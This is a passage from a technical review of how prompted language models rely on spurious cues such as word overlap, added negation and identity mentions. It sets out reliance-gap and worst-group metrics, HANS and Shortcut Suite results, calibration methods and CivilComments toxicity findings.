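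The prompt's wording probably doesn't affect all texts equally. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) used 64 variants of a zero-shot prompt and found that models' labels often varied most across the variants on texts that people also found ambiguous. If the reversed set contains more such texts than the aligned set, changing the wording will change its accuracy more, and the difference between the sets will depend on the prompt. It is better to measure the difference under several reasonable wordings and report the range than to pick one prompt by its overall accuracy.

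### Three measures

Call the two labels of a task 1 and 0. Let the cue have the value 1 when it points to label 1, and 0 when it points to label 0. If reviews are simply positive (1) or negative (0), a mention of ambiance is cue value 1 and no mention is cue value 0. Write a(y, c) for the model's accuracy on examples with true label y and cue value c. The following figures are invented:

| Group | Set | Accuracy |
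|---|---|---|
| Positive, mentions ambiance: a(1, 1) | Aligned | 90% |
| Negative, no mention: a(0, 0) | Aligned | 80% |
| Positive, no mention: a(1, 0) | Reversed | 70% |
| Negative, mentions ambiance: a(0, 1) | Reversed | 60% |

Accuracy averaged over labels gives every label equal weight, however many examples it has:

A_aligned = ½ [a(1, 1) + a(0, 0)]

A_reversed = ½ [a(1, 0) + a(0, 1)]

Worst-group accuracy is the smallest of the four numbers:

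W = min { a(1, 1), a(0, 0), a(1, 0), a(0, 1) }

The reliance gap is the difference between the two sets:

G = A_aligned − A_reversed

Here the averages are 85 and 65 percent, so the reliance gap is 20 points and worst-group accuracy is 60 percent.

The gap has a sampling error like any other estimate. If each group has n examples and the examples are independent, its standard error is

SE(G) = ½ √{ [sum of a(1 − a) over the four groups] / n }.

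With 400 reviews per group, the standard error of the gap is 2.1 points, and the 95 percent interval runs from about 16 to 24 points. If the last group had only 59 reviews, the standard error would be 3.6 points. Small groups also bias worst-group accuracy downward, because the lowest of several noisy estimates is on average below the true minimum.

### Why a constant preference cancels

Let q(y, c) be the share of examples in a group to which the model gives label 1. For positive reviews this is the accuracy, and for negative reviews it is one minus the accuracy:

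a(1, c) = q(1, c) and a(0, c) = 1 − q(0, c).

Substituting these into the gap gives

G = ½ { [q(1, 1) − q(1, 0)] + [q(0, 1) − q(0, 0)] }.

Each square bracket compares texts with the same true label but different cue values. The gap is therefore the average increase in the share of "positive" answers when the cue points to "positive", with the true label held fixed. In the example, mentioning ambiance raises this share from 70 to 90 percent among positive reviews and from 20 to 40 percent among negative ones.

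Now suppose the model ignores the text in a fraction λ of cases and then answers "positive" with probability π. Every share changes in the same way:

q′(y, c) = (1 − λ) q(y, c) + λπ.

The term λπ is the same in all four groups, so it disappears from both subtractions:

G′ = (1 − λ) G.

A model that doesn't use the cue has a gap of zero, however strongly it prefers one label. For example, a model that always answers "positive" gets 50 percent on each set. With more than two labels, the preference cancels out in the same way for each label separately, which is why the earlier model that gives every restaurant review a 4 has no gap.

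The preference can still shrink a real gap. If the model in the example automatically answers "positive" half the time, its reliance gap falls from 20 points to 10, although the cue has the same influence whenever the model reads the text. Worst-group accuracy also falls, from 60 to 30 percent, because the automatic answers are wrong for every negative review. It would also fall if the model never used the cue, so a low worst-group accuracy shows that some group fares badly but not why.

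The derivation requires both labels to appear in both sets, with accuracy computed separately for each label. It also assumes that the label preference is the same whether or not the cue is present. If a mention of the decor makes a model more inclined to answer "positive", the formula correctly counts that as reliance. But if longer prompts make a model answer "positive" more often and reviews that mention ambiance are longer, length will also produce a gap. To attribute the gap to the cue, researchers need texts that are otherwise comparable within each label and must handle unreadable answers the same way in every group.

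### What HANS leaves out

Because every pair in HANS has complete word overlap, the two low-overlap groups are missing. Taking label 1 to be "entailment" and cue value 1 to be high overlap, the difference between aligned and reversed accuracy is

a(1, 1) − a(0, 1) = q(1, 1) + q(0, 1) − 1.

The two shares now add up instead of cancelling, and any general preference for "entailment" raises them both. Two invented models show how much can hide in this figure:

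| Share of pairs labelled "entailment" | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Entailed, high overlap | 90% | 90% |
| Not entailed, high overlap | 50% | 50% |
| Entailed, low overlap | 90% | 70% |
| Not entailed, low overlap | 50% | 10% |
| Accuracy difference on high-overlap pairs alone | 40 points | 40 points |
| Reliance gap from all four groups | 0 points | 30 points |

Models A and B get the same scores on a test like HANS, with 90 percent of the entailed pairs and 50 percent of the non-entailed pairs correct. The low-overlap pairs show that model A predicts "entailment" too often regardless of overlap, while model B does so mainly when word overlap is high.

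A preference for "neutral" has the opposite effect. McCoy and colleagues tested models that chose among three labels, then counted both "neutral" and "contradiction" as "non-entailment". Under this rule, a model that picks one of the three labels at random gets 33 percent of the entailed pairs right and 67 percent of the non-entailed pairs, which looks like resistance to the cue.

Suppose model B answers "neutral" to 60 percent of pairs regardless of their content and behaves as before on the rest. It now gets 36 percent of the entailed high-overlap pairs right and 80 percent of the non-entailed ones. Its reliance gap across all four groups is still 12 points, 40 percent of the original 30, but anyone looking only at the 80 percent would call it robust.

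The result can also depend on whether the top label is chosen before or after "neutral" and "contradiction" are merged. If a model gives "entailment" a probability of 0.40, "neutral" 0.35 and "contradiction" 0.25, choosing the top label first yields "entailment", but adding the probabilities of "neutral" and "contradiction" first yields "non-entailment" with 0.60. McCoy and colleagues tried both rules and found little difference, because their fine-tuned models almost always put more than half the probability on one label. A zero-shot model may spread probability more evenly across the labels, so its HANS score can depend on which rule is used.

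### The UNMASK screening test

Ravuru and Srivastava use a test in *UNMASK* that avoids the problem with HANS and needs only two groups. They take examples whose true label is not the one the cue suggests, and compare how often the model gives the suggested label with the cue present and with it absent:

r_present = P(model gives the suggested label | cue present, true label differs)

r_absent = P(model gives the suggested label | cue absent, true label differs)

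In the earlier notation, the difference between these rates is q(0, 1) − q(0, 0), the second bracket of the reliance gap, so a constant label preference cancels here too. In the table, both rates are 50 percent for model A, and they are 50 and 10 percent for model B. To apply the test to overlap, a researcher can keep the non-entailed pairs from HANS and add non-entailed pairs with low overlap, preferably with similar grammar.

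Ravuru and Srivastava applied the test to fine-tuned classifiers, but nothing in it requires fine-tuning. Suppose a zero-shot model wrongly calls 120 of 400 negative reviews positive when they mention ambiance, and 96 of 400 when they don't. The rates are 30 and 24 percent, and the pooled rate p is 216/800, or 27 percent. If the cue made no difference, the standard error of the difference would be

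√[p(1 − p)(1/400 + 1/400)] = √(0.27 × 0.73 × 0.005) = 0.031.

The observed difference of 0.06 is 1.91 standard errors. A one-sided test for an increase gives a p-value of about 0.028, so the cue passes at the usual 5 percent level. The evidence is still weak, since the two-sided 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from just below zero to about 0.12. Screening ten unrelated cues at the 5 percent level also carries a 40 percent chance of at least one false alarm.

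The calculation also treats the examples as independent. A thousand HANS pairs from one template are nearly the same sentence with different nouns, so the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives. Mamaev and colleagues dealt with related texts by resampling them together in blocks, and the same method would work for templates. If the two groups are the same texts with and without an inserted cue, a paired test such as McNemar's is more suitable, because it uses only the texts on which the answer changed.

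The screening test also covers only negative reviews, so it would miss a model that makes no extra mistakes on those but marks down positive reviews when they don't mention ambiance. The groups may differ in other ways, too. For example, complaints about the decor could lower r_present and hide some reliance.

For these reasons, Ravuru and Srivastava use the test as a filter before a more demanding one. One language model makes small edits that remove the cue while keeping the correct label, and another checks the result. If the probability of the label the cue suggests then falls reliably, and by more than a set minimum, they conclude that the classifier uses the cue. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct label. The second test matters because one pattern in their sentence-pair data, "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, correlated strongly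 with "contradiction" but failed the test for both classifiers.

### What calibration can repair

Calibration is meant to remove a label preference by estimating it and correcting the model's probabilities. In contextual calibration, researchers replace the review with a meaningless input such as "N/A" and record the label probabilities. They divide the probabilities for each real review by these values. Suppose the model gives "positive" 0.8 for the meaningless input and 0.7 for a real review. The corrected scores are 0.7/0.8 = 0.875 for "positive" and 0.3/0.2 = 1.5 for "negative", so the prediction changes to "negative". Domain-context calibration uses random words from the task's texts instead of "N/A". Batch calibration subtracts the average log-odds over the test examples from each example's log-odds.

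The choice of calibration method makes a large difference. Guo and Yuan had 45 conditions with eight examples in the prompt in which a model gave nearly everything the same label. Contextual calibration repaired 16 of these. Batch calibration restored a balanced mix of labels in all 45, but accuracy recovered in only 36, because in the other nine the model's probabilities contained no usable information about the individual texts. Reif and Schwartz found that contextual calibration made label preference substantially worse in instruction-tuned models, whereas the random-word version helped when prompts had few or no examples. In Wang, Zhou and colleagues' experiments with reversed scales, contextual calibration did not reduce the changes in ratings.

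When calibration works, it can reveal a reliance gap hidden by a strong preference for one label. Suppose the content of a review adds 1 to the log-odds of "positive" or subtracts 1, and the cue does the same. If the model answers at random according to the resulting probabilities, the reliance gap is 38 points. A preference for "positive" might add a constant 3 to all the log-odds, which reduces the gap to 13 points because most answers are now "positive" regardless of the cue. Subtracting the 3 restores the 38-point gap. If the model instead always gives the likelier label, the added 3 makes every answer "positive" and the gap is zero. When a model hardly ever uses one of the labels, a gap of zero is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't rely on the cue.

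Subtracting a constant doesn't change the cue's effect, because it shifts the log-odds equally for reviews that mention ambiance and reviews that don't. Calibration also cannot recover refusals or answers that the parsing program missed, and it is hard to apply to reasoning models, which generate a long text before giving the label.

Batch calibration also assumes that the average log-odds over the batch reflect only the model's general preference for one label. If 80 percent of the reviews are negative, moving the average to zero will push some of them to "positive". HANS has balanced labels, but every pair has high overlap, so the average includes the effect of overlap along with any general preference for "entailment". Subtracting it removes both, and Model B could then look as if it had never relied on overlap. Estimating the correction on a balanced mixture of high-overlap and low-overlap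 pairs, and then applying it to HANS, avoids this.

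## Word overlap and negation in sentence-pair tasks

Much of the published evidence on how prompted models handle word overlap and negation comes from the Shortcut Suite tests. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) built most of the suite around natural language inference in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* They tested eight instruction-tuned models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, Google's Gemini Pro, three sizes of Meta's LLaMA2-Chat, and two small open models, ChatGLM3-6B and Mistral-7B.

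They compared each model's accuracy on 3,000 ordinary pairs from MultiNLI with its accuracy on six sets that contain a cue. Three of these come from HANS, with 3,000 pairs for each of its rules of thumb (lexical overlap, subsequence and constituent), half of them entailed. The other three are altered versions of the ordinary pairs:

- **Negation:** the hypothesis ends in an added phrase such as "and green is not red".
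- **Position:** a phrase without negation, such as "and red is red", appears five times at the start or end of the premise or hypothesis.
- **Style:** a program rewrites the premise in the style of the Bible.

Each model received four kinds of prompt. The plain zero-shot prompt asked only for a label. The second added three random MultiNLI examples, and the third asked the model to reason step by step before answering. The fourth included both the examples and the step-by-step instruction, with GPT-4 supplying the reasoning for the examples.

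### Zero-shot results on HANS

The table gives the zero-shot results of Yuan and colleagues, rounded to whole percentages. In the three HANS columns, the first number is accuracy on entailed pairs and the second is accuracy on non-entailed pairs.

| Model | Ordinary pairs | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86 | 97 / 100 | 96 / 74 | 97 / 80 |
| Gemini Pro | 76 | 81 / 98 | 89 / 49 | 78 / 47 |
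| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 57 | 70 / 84 | 59 / 58 | 68 / 40 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-70B | 58 | 67 / 41 | 62 / 54 | 78 / 35 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-13B | 54 | 99 / 42 | 100 / 6 | 96 / 1 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-7B | 42 | 77 / 40 | 73 / 46 | 61 / 25 |
| Mistral-7B | 49 | 54 / 96 | 58 / 74 | 49 / 76 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 40 | 75 / 42 | 82 / 26 | 79 / 15 |

LLaMA2-Chat-13B comes closest to following the cue alone, with 99.7 percent accuracy on entailed subsequence pairs and 6.0 percent on non-entailed ones. Its preference for "entailment" on ordinary pairs can't fully explain this gap. Its accuracy on those pairs was 54.3 percent across three equally common labels, so even if it got every entailed pair right, it must have averaged at least 31 percent on the other two labels. It therefore rejected entailment far more often on ordinary pairs than on subsequence or constituent pairs. The word overlap or the harder grammar of HANS may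 have caused the difference.

Mistral-7B has the opposite tendency. It got 96.2 percent of the non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs right, but only 53.9 percent of the entailed ones. Yuan and colleagues report that it answered "neutral" too often on ordinary pairs, and "neutral" counts as correct on every non-entailed HANS pair, so its high score on those pairs may not reflect resistance to the cue.

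A measure that treats both models more fairly is how much more often a model answers "entailment" when that is correct than when it isn't:

separation = accuracy on entailed pairs + accuracy on non-entailed pairs − 100.

A model that gives every pair the same label has a separation of zero. On lexical overlap pairs, separation is 97 points for GPT-4, 50 for Mistral-7B, 41 for LLaMA2-Chat-13B and 8 for LLaMA2-Chat-70B. On constituent pairs, separation is slightly or clearly negative for LLaMA2-Chat-7B, LLaMA2-Chat-13B and ChatGLM3-6B, so these models accepted a hypothesis at least as often when it didn't follow as when it did. They couldn't do this part of the task, and their errors could come from word overlap or from a tendency to favor one label regardless of the pair.

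HANS has no low-overlap pairs, but its sets differ in how closely the hypothesis copies the premise. Subsequence pairs repeat part of the premise word for word, whereas lexical-overlap pairs reorder its words or leave gaps. Gemini Pro's rate of "entailment" answers was higher in the subsequence set than in the lexical-overlap set, by 7 percentage points on entailed pairs and 49 on non-entailed pairs. The average increase, 28 points, is a reliance gap with word-for-word copying as the cue. This gap is 13 points for GPT-4 and positive for six of the eight models. Some of it may be due to grammar, since the two sets also use different constructions.

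*DecodingTrust* (2023), a broad assessment of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, reports zero-shot results for six sentence constructions, with 1,000 entailed and 1,000 non-entailed pairs for each. Both models got nearly all the passives right. On relative clauses and prepositional phrases, GPT-4 scored 95 to 98 percent and GPT-3.5 89 to 91 percent. But on clauses that follow a verb, where entailment depends on the verb, GPT-4 scored 58 percent and GPT-3.5 59 percent. For example, "The professors knew that the students ran" entails "The students ran", but "The lawyers believed that the tourists shouted" doesn't entail "The tourists shouted".

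For GPT-4, accuracy on the two labels differed by 84 points on these clauses, so it got nearly everything right for one label and about 16 percent for the other. *DecodingTrust* doesn't report which label had the higher accuracy. Adverbs such as "clearly" and "hopefully" were also difficult, especially for GPT-3.5, which scored 57 percent. Every construction has complete word overlap, so overlap alone can't explain why these models handled passives perfectly and failed on "knew" and "believed". In the difficult pairs, the correct label depends on what a particular word implies about whether something happened.

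### Added negation

GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6 to 54.3 percent when a phrase with a negation followed the hypothesis. Much of this drop also occurred with phrases that contain no negation:

| Model (zero-shot) | Ordinary pairs | One phrase with negation | Five phrases without negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.6 | 54.3 | 67.4 |
| Gemini Pro | 76.2 | 53.1 | 56.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56.7 | 39.8 | 43.3 |
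| LLaMA2-Chat-70B | 57.7 | 52.4 | 53.9 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-13B | 54.3 | 54.6 | 55.4 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-7B | 42.1 | 37.7 | 39.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 49.4 | 38.1 | 40.5 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 40.0 | 32.8 | 34.7 |

For every model except GPT-4, scores on the two altered sets are within 3.5 points of each other. Adding an irrelevant statement seems to cause most of the drop in performance, whether or not the statement contains "not".

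The comparison is imperfect because the negated phrase appears once, always at the end of the hypothesis, while the other phrases appear five times and are in the premise half the time. Yuan and colleagues also give accuracy for each position, and the averages of these figures closely match their step-by-step results. Under step-by-step prompting, GPT-4 got 81.3 percent of ordinary pairs right. Five plain phrases at the end of the hypothesis lowered this to 71.2 percent, and a single negated phrase in the same place lowered it to 58.3 percent. The additional drop of about 13 points suggests that negation itself affected GPT-4. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini Pro did slightly better with the negated phrase than with the five plain ones.

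GPT-4 also answered "contradiction" more often on the negation set, as would be expected if it treated negation as a sign of contradiction. LLaMA2-Chat-13B did the same, but its accuracy hardly changed. It had been answering "entailment" too often, so switching some answers to "contradiction" could correct as many errors as it caused. Measuring its reliance on negation would require separate figures for contradictory pairs and for all other pairs.

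Some of the negation set's labels are also disputable. Yuan and colleagues chose at random among six phrases, and two of them, "and nothing comes from nothing" and "and history never change", aren't true by logic alone. A careful reader could say that a premise about a hotel booking doesn't entail that history never changes, and answer "neutral" where the label is "entailment". About a third of the pairs are labeled "entailment" and a third of the phrases have this problem, so it affects roughly one pair in nine. That could account for up to 11 of the 31 points GPT-4 lost.

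The same kind of phrase lowered accuracy much less in sentiment classification. When Yuan and colleagues added it to sentences from film reviews, GPT-4's zero-shot accuracy fell from 93.0 to 90.2 percent and Gemini Pro's from 92.7 to 87.8. LLaMA2-Chat-7B lost the most, 8 points. A model can ignore "and green is not red" when judging whether someone liked a film, but in the entailment task the phrase is part of the claim it has to check.

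### Paraphrases

For paraphrase detection, Yuan and colleagues tested models on ordinary question pairs from Quora and on PAWS, whose pairs share most of their words whether or not they mean the same thing. GPT-4 scored 73.7 percent on the Quora pairs and 64.2 percent on PAWS. Gemini Pro fell from 75.9 to 47.4 percent, and the five open models all scored between 49.5 and 52.0 percent on PAWS. Models called more pairs duplicates on PAWS, as they would if they relied on word overlap.

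However, the two datasets may have been labeled by different standards. GPT-3.5 Turbo beat GPT-4 on both, scoring 81.2 and 74.3 percent, although it was far worse at entailment. GPT-4 may have applied a different criterion for when two questions count as duplicates. If so, part of its drop could reflect the difference in labeling standards. Separate accuracies for true and false paraphrases would make these scores easier to interpret.

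### Model size

Yuan and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on shortcuts, both zero-shot and with examples in the prompt. The three LLaMA2-Chat models are the main evidence. Their accuracy on non-entailed HANS pairs, first zero-shot and then with three MultiNLI examples, was as follows (in percent):

| Model | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 40.0 → 75.3 | 46.4 → 59.5 | 25.4 → 33.1 |
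| 13B | 42.2 → 48.5 | 6.0 → 12.4 | 0.8 → 12.1 |
| 70B | 40.7 → 3.6 | 53.8 → 3.1 | 34.9 → 1.6 |

The zero-shot figures don't support the conclusion. The 13B model did worst on two of the three sets, and the 70B model did at least as well as the 7B model on all three. With examples, accuracy does fall steadily with size, and the 70B model answered "entailment" to nearly every HANS pair. It still got 57.8 percent of ordinary pairs right, so it wasn't answering "entailment" to every pair.

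The newer LLaMA3 models fit the claim better in one case, constituent pairs. When these pairs were not entailed, zero-shot accuracy was 40.1 percent for the 8B model and 11.1 percent for the 70B model, and separation fell from 19 to −5 points. On non-entailed subsequence pairs, the 70B model was also less accurate (39.9 against 48.3 percent), but it accepted more of the entailed pairs, so its separation was slightly higher. On lexical overlap pairs, the 70B model was more accurate with both labels.

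A model's training can matter more than its size. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (Mueller, Webson and colleagues, 2023) tested ten models on HANS with eight MultiNLI examples in the prompt. PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, got 60 percent of the non-entailed pairs right, and Llama 2, with 70 billion, got 68 percent. Flan-PaLM, an instruction-tuned PaLM of the same size, got only 39 percent. All three scored at least 94 percent on entailed pairs.

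### Written reasoning

Yuan and colleagues found that chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, notably reduced reliance on shortcuts. On constituent pairs, with no examples in the prompt, it made LLaMA2-Chat-13B answer "entailment" less often but did not help it distinguish entailed from non-entailed pairs. Accuracy on the non-entailed pairs rose from 0.8 to 41.7 percent, but accuracy on the entailed pairs fell from 95.9 to 53.9 percent, and separation went from −3 to −4 points.

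GPT-4's accuracy rose from 80.0 to 94.0 percent on non-entailed constituent pairs and barely changed on entailed ones, but it fell from 73.5 to 61.3 percent on non-entailed subsequence pairs. Averaged over all eight models, written reasoning changed separation from 45 to 49 points on lexical overlap, from 25 to 23 on subsequence and from 15 to 20 on constituent pairs. These changes are small compared with the jumps in accuracy on non-entailed pairs alone.

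Reasoning helped the closed models more when the hypothesis contained an added negation. The drop in performance caused by the negation shrank from 23 to 8 points for Gemini Pro and from 31 to 23 for GPT-4. For Mistral-7B, the drop grew from 11 to 23 points because reasoning helped much more on ordinary pairs than on altered ones.

The written steps show some of the mistakes. Given "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers", Gemini Pro wrote that "The professor recommended the bankers" restates the same idea. Another response took "The doctors that believed the managers introduced the bankers" to mean that some doctors believed the managers had made the introduction. The text alone doesn't show whether the model misread the grammar or whether the shared words biased it towards "entailment" and it produced a justification to match.

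Yuan and colleagues also scored the explanations by having a second model check their steps for contradictions. This score is a poor measure of how much a model relies on a cue. With step-by-step prompts, GPT-4 got every non-entailed lexical-overlap pair right, but only 11.3 percent of its explanations passed the check. An explanation of such a pair has to restate the premise and the hypothesis, which often conflict, so the second model may have counted a correct account of that conflict as a contradiction between steps.

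Mueller and colleagues found that including written reasoning in the examples often lowered accuracy on non-entailed pairs. For text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from the GPT-3.5 series, accuracy on these pairs fell from 91 to 57 percent, while accuracy on entailed pairs rose from 72 to 97. On non-entailed pairs, Llama 2 fell from 68 to 51 percent and GPT-4 from 64 to 58, but CodeLlama, a version of Llama 2 further trained on computer code, rose from 69 to 79. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 8 percent on entailed pairs and 9 percent on non-entailed pairs. Random yes-or-no answers would score about 50 percent on each, so most of its responses probably contained no readable answer.

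Yuan and colleagues let the models reason in their own words, while Mueller and colleagues provided hand-written examples that name the subject, verb and object of each sentence and then give the answer. A model can imitate such a list without checking whether the same person does the action in both sentences. Mueller and colleagues' prompts also always contained MultiNLI examples. In Shortcut Suite, adding examples to the step-by-step prompt lowered Gemini Pro's accuracy on non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs from 94.6 to 64.5 percent, and Mistral-7B's on non-entailed constituent pairs from 58.4 to 32.3 percent. The examples may therefore explain part of the disagreement between the two studies.

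### Examples in the prompt

Yuan and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo with two sources of examples. The table again gives accuracy on entailed and then non-entailed pairs:

| Prompt | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 69.5 / 83.8 | 58.6 / 58.3 | 67.5 / 40.2 |
| Examples from MultiNLI | 93.3 / 38.7 | 91.3 / 23.3 | 96.7 / 9.3 |
| Examples from the set being tested | 86.3 / 90.3 | 81.7 / 56.3 | 82.3 / 35.0 |

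Adding MultiNLI examples to the prompt raised accuracy on ordinary pairs from 56.7 to 61.7 percent, but it also made the model answer "entailment" to most HANS pairs. Someone who checked only the ordinary pairs would have chosen this prompt over the zero-shot one.

Yuan and colleagues say that the model did worse with examples than without them, even when the examples came from the tested set. Their figures show this only for the non-entailed subsequence and constituent pairs, where accuracy fell by 2 and 5 points. Accuracy on the entailed pairs rose by much more, and the model also did better on the negation, position and style sets.

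A handful of examples in a prompt can link word overlap to a label, which an instruction without examples can't do. In MultiNLI, a randomly chosen example with high overlap will probably be labeled entailment. The mix of labels in the examples can also skew the model's answers. Three examples drawn at random from a dataset with three equally common labels include all three labels only 22 percent of the time.

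Smith, Patwary and colleagues (2022), in *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*, studied word-overlap effects in a 530-billion-parameter model that Microsoft and NVIDIA had pretrained but not instruction-tuned. On HANS, posed as a true-or-false question, the model scored 51.6 percent zero-shot, 60.0 percent with one example and 73.2 percent with several. The zero-shot score is weak evidence about overlap because the model strongly preferred one of the two answers and, on average, gave 30 percent of the probability to words other than "True" and "False". With two examples, that share fell to zero.

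The model was more likely to answer "non-entailment" when the prompt contained more non-entailed examples. With two examples, accuracy rose from 70.2 to 73 percent when both were entailed, because this offset the model's existing bias. Adding examples also helped when they could come from the same template as the test pair. When Smith and colleagues excluded such examples, only the most thoroughly trained version of the model kept improving beyond the first few examples.

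With 32 examples and a correction for label preference, the model still seemed to respond to close copying. Its average accuracy was 64 percent on entailed and 98 percent on non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs, compared with 84 and 61 percent on subsequence pairs. It therefore answered "entailment" more often for both labels when the hypothesis was an unbroken piece of the premise, by an average of 28 percentage points, about the same as for Gemini Pro.

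*DecodingTrust* deliberately built the correlation into the examples. Each prompt contained eight sentence pairs that shared a construction and a label, and eight pairs from another dataset with the opposite label. For clauses after a verb, GPT-3.5 scored 56 percent when the pairs with that construction were labelled "entailment" and 78 percent when they were labelled "non-entailment". The difference between its accuracies on the two labels was 86 points in the first case and 30 in the second, compared with 81 zero-shot. These changes suggest that GPT-3.5 already tended to answer "entailment" before it was given any examples.

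The effect was reversed for GPT-4. Non-entailed examples widened the difference from 84 to 98 points, and entailed ones narrowed it to 66. GPT-4 probably already favoured "non-entailment" and rejected even hypotheses that follow from "knew that", which is the opposite of relying on overlap. In Shortcut Suite, though, GPT-4 accepted nearly all entailed constituent pairs, which include the same construction. The prompt or the version of GPT-4 may explain why the two results disagree.

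Biased examples, which all had the same label, sometimes helped. For relative clauses and prepositional phrases, GPT-4's accuracies on entailed and non-entailed pairs came within about a point of each other, whichever label the examples had. Repeated examples of a construction may have helped the model interpret it.

Results with examples also vary widely between studies. On non-entailed constituent pairs, GPT-4 scored 92 percent with Yuan and colleagues' three MultiNLI examples and 49 percent with Mueller and colleagues' eight. The second figure comes from 100 pairs, so its margin of error is about 10 points, far less than the 43-point difference.

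### Models of 2025 and 2026

Zero-shot HANS and PAWS scores for the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026 are hard to find, and so are tests with added negation, so it is unclear how current models respond to these cues by default. They are much better at difficult reasoning than GPT-4 was in 2023 and may well score high on HANS. But HANS has been public since 2019, so a high score could also come from training on its sentences or templates.

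*Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports that the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 1B scored 52.3 percent on HANS with examples in the prompt. Because the model has only a billion parameters, this result is weak evidence about larger models. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tended to be more accurate on inference pairs with more word overlap, but those pairs also tended to have shorter sentences, which may be easier.

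The closest evidence on leading models concerns everyday decisions. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, started from a popular social media question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The short distance suggests walking, but the car has to be there. They wrote 100 pairs of such scenarios in which a small edit removes the hidden requirement and reverses the sensible choice. In one pair, the edit replaces a couch, which is too heavy to carry, with a lamp.

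The paper's main measure is separation under another name. It is how often a model chooses the more demanding option when the requirement applies, minus how often it chooses that option when the requirement doesn't apply. GPT-5.4 chose it 92 percent of the time when the requirement applied and 31 percent when it didn't, a separation of 61 points. Claude Opus 4.6 always chose it when the requirement applied, but also chose it 18 percent of the time when it didn't. Human raters had a separation of 87 points, which only DeepSeek V4 Pro exceeded, with 88.

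Li and colleagues also varied the distance to the car wash and measured how strongly seven open models preferred walking. The preference weakened with distance much as it did for a trip to a coffee shop, where distance should affect the choice. The need to bring the car made the models lean more towards driving at every distance, but distance still influenced their answers. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, correctly chose to drive in every version of the car-wash question, mainly because its preference for walking was weak even for coffee 10 metres away.

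## Topic, identity and wording cues in single texts

When a model classifies a single text, the cue is often something the text mentions. For example, an online comment may name a religion, a review may be about food, or a medical note may record that the patient drinks. None of these cues determines whether the comment is toxic, the review is positive or the patient takes drugs.

### Toxic comments that mention a group

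Adila, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models*, tested ChatGPT on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity. The prompt was "Is this a toxic comment? Answer with yes/no". ChatGPT was right 85.6 percent of the time on average but only 19.2 percent in its worst group. The researchers report that this group contains 520 of the 133,782 comments, which puts the standard error under two points, so chance can't explain the low figure.

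The result doesn't show that mentions of an identity misled ChatGPT, because toxic comments are rare, at about 8 percent of the full collection under the cut-off used in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026). At that rate, a program that always answered "no" would be right about 92 percent of the time but score 0 percent in every toxic group. ChatGPT may also have favored "no", or it may have called most harmless comments about one identity toxic. Adila and colleagues don't say which group had the lowest accuracy.

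The usual grouping of CivilComments can't settle this either. It crosses two labels with eight identities, and all 16 groups contain only comments that mention an identity, so there is no group without identity mentions for comparison. HANS has the same problem with word overlap, because it has no low-overlap examples. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) uses a coarser grouping, which crosses the two labels with whether a comment mentions any of the identities. Researchers can compute a reliance gap from those four groups, but merging the identities can hide a problem with one of them. Worst-group figures from the two groupings aren't comparable.

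As a comparison for the 16 groups, Ravuru and Srivastava cite a worst-group accuracy of 70.1 percent for a fine-tuned classifier with its last layer retrained on balanced groups.

### Figures from embedding models

Most of the other "zero-shot" results on CivilComments come from embedding models, which don't follow instructions. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, which is a list of numbers. To classify a comment, researchers embed the comment and a short description of each label, then choose the label whose vector is most similar to the comment's.

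| Model | Average accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| **Instruction-tuned** | | |
| ChatGPT | 85.6 | 19.2 |
| **Trained on natural language inference** | | |
| BART-MNLI | 32.5 | 15.7 |
| **Embedding models** | | |
| BERT | 48.1 | 33.3 |
| BERT with RoboShot | 49.7 | 42.3 |
| Ada | 56.2 | 43.2 |
| Ada with RoboShot | 56.6 | 44.9 |
| mGTE | 80.2 | 33.1 |
| mGTE with cues named | 71.0 | 53.2 |

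RoboShot is the method that Adila and colleagues propose. For CivilComments, they find directions *v* in the vector space that correspond to mentions of identity groups, and remove each one from the comment's vector *x*:

x ← x − (⟨x, v⟩ / ⟨v, v⟩) v.

The remainder has no component along *v*, so that direction can't shift the comment's classification towards either label. This raised worst-group accuracy by 9 points for BERT and less than 2 for Ada. Both models still did far worse on average than always answering "no" would.

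The last two rows come from *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2024), where the "prompts" are label descriptions. The plain ones are "offensive" and "non-offensive", and the longer ones follow the pattern "an offensive comment about hypocrisy". With the longer ones, each label gets a description for every cue, and a comment takes the label of the closest description. A comment about hypocrisy therefore has a description that matches its topic under both labels. None of the descriptions includes an instruction to ignore a cue.

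The cues also differ from those in RoboShot. They are words such as "troll", "hypocrisy", "work" and "talk". Păduraru and colleagues found them by training a simple classifier on labelled comments and checking which unrelated concepts its weights had moved towards. The method therefore needs labelled data, even though the final classification step involves no training.

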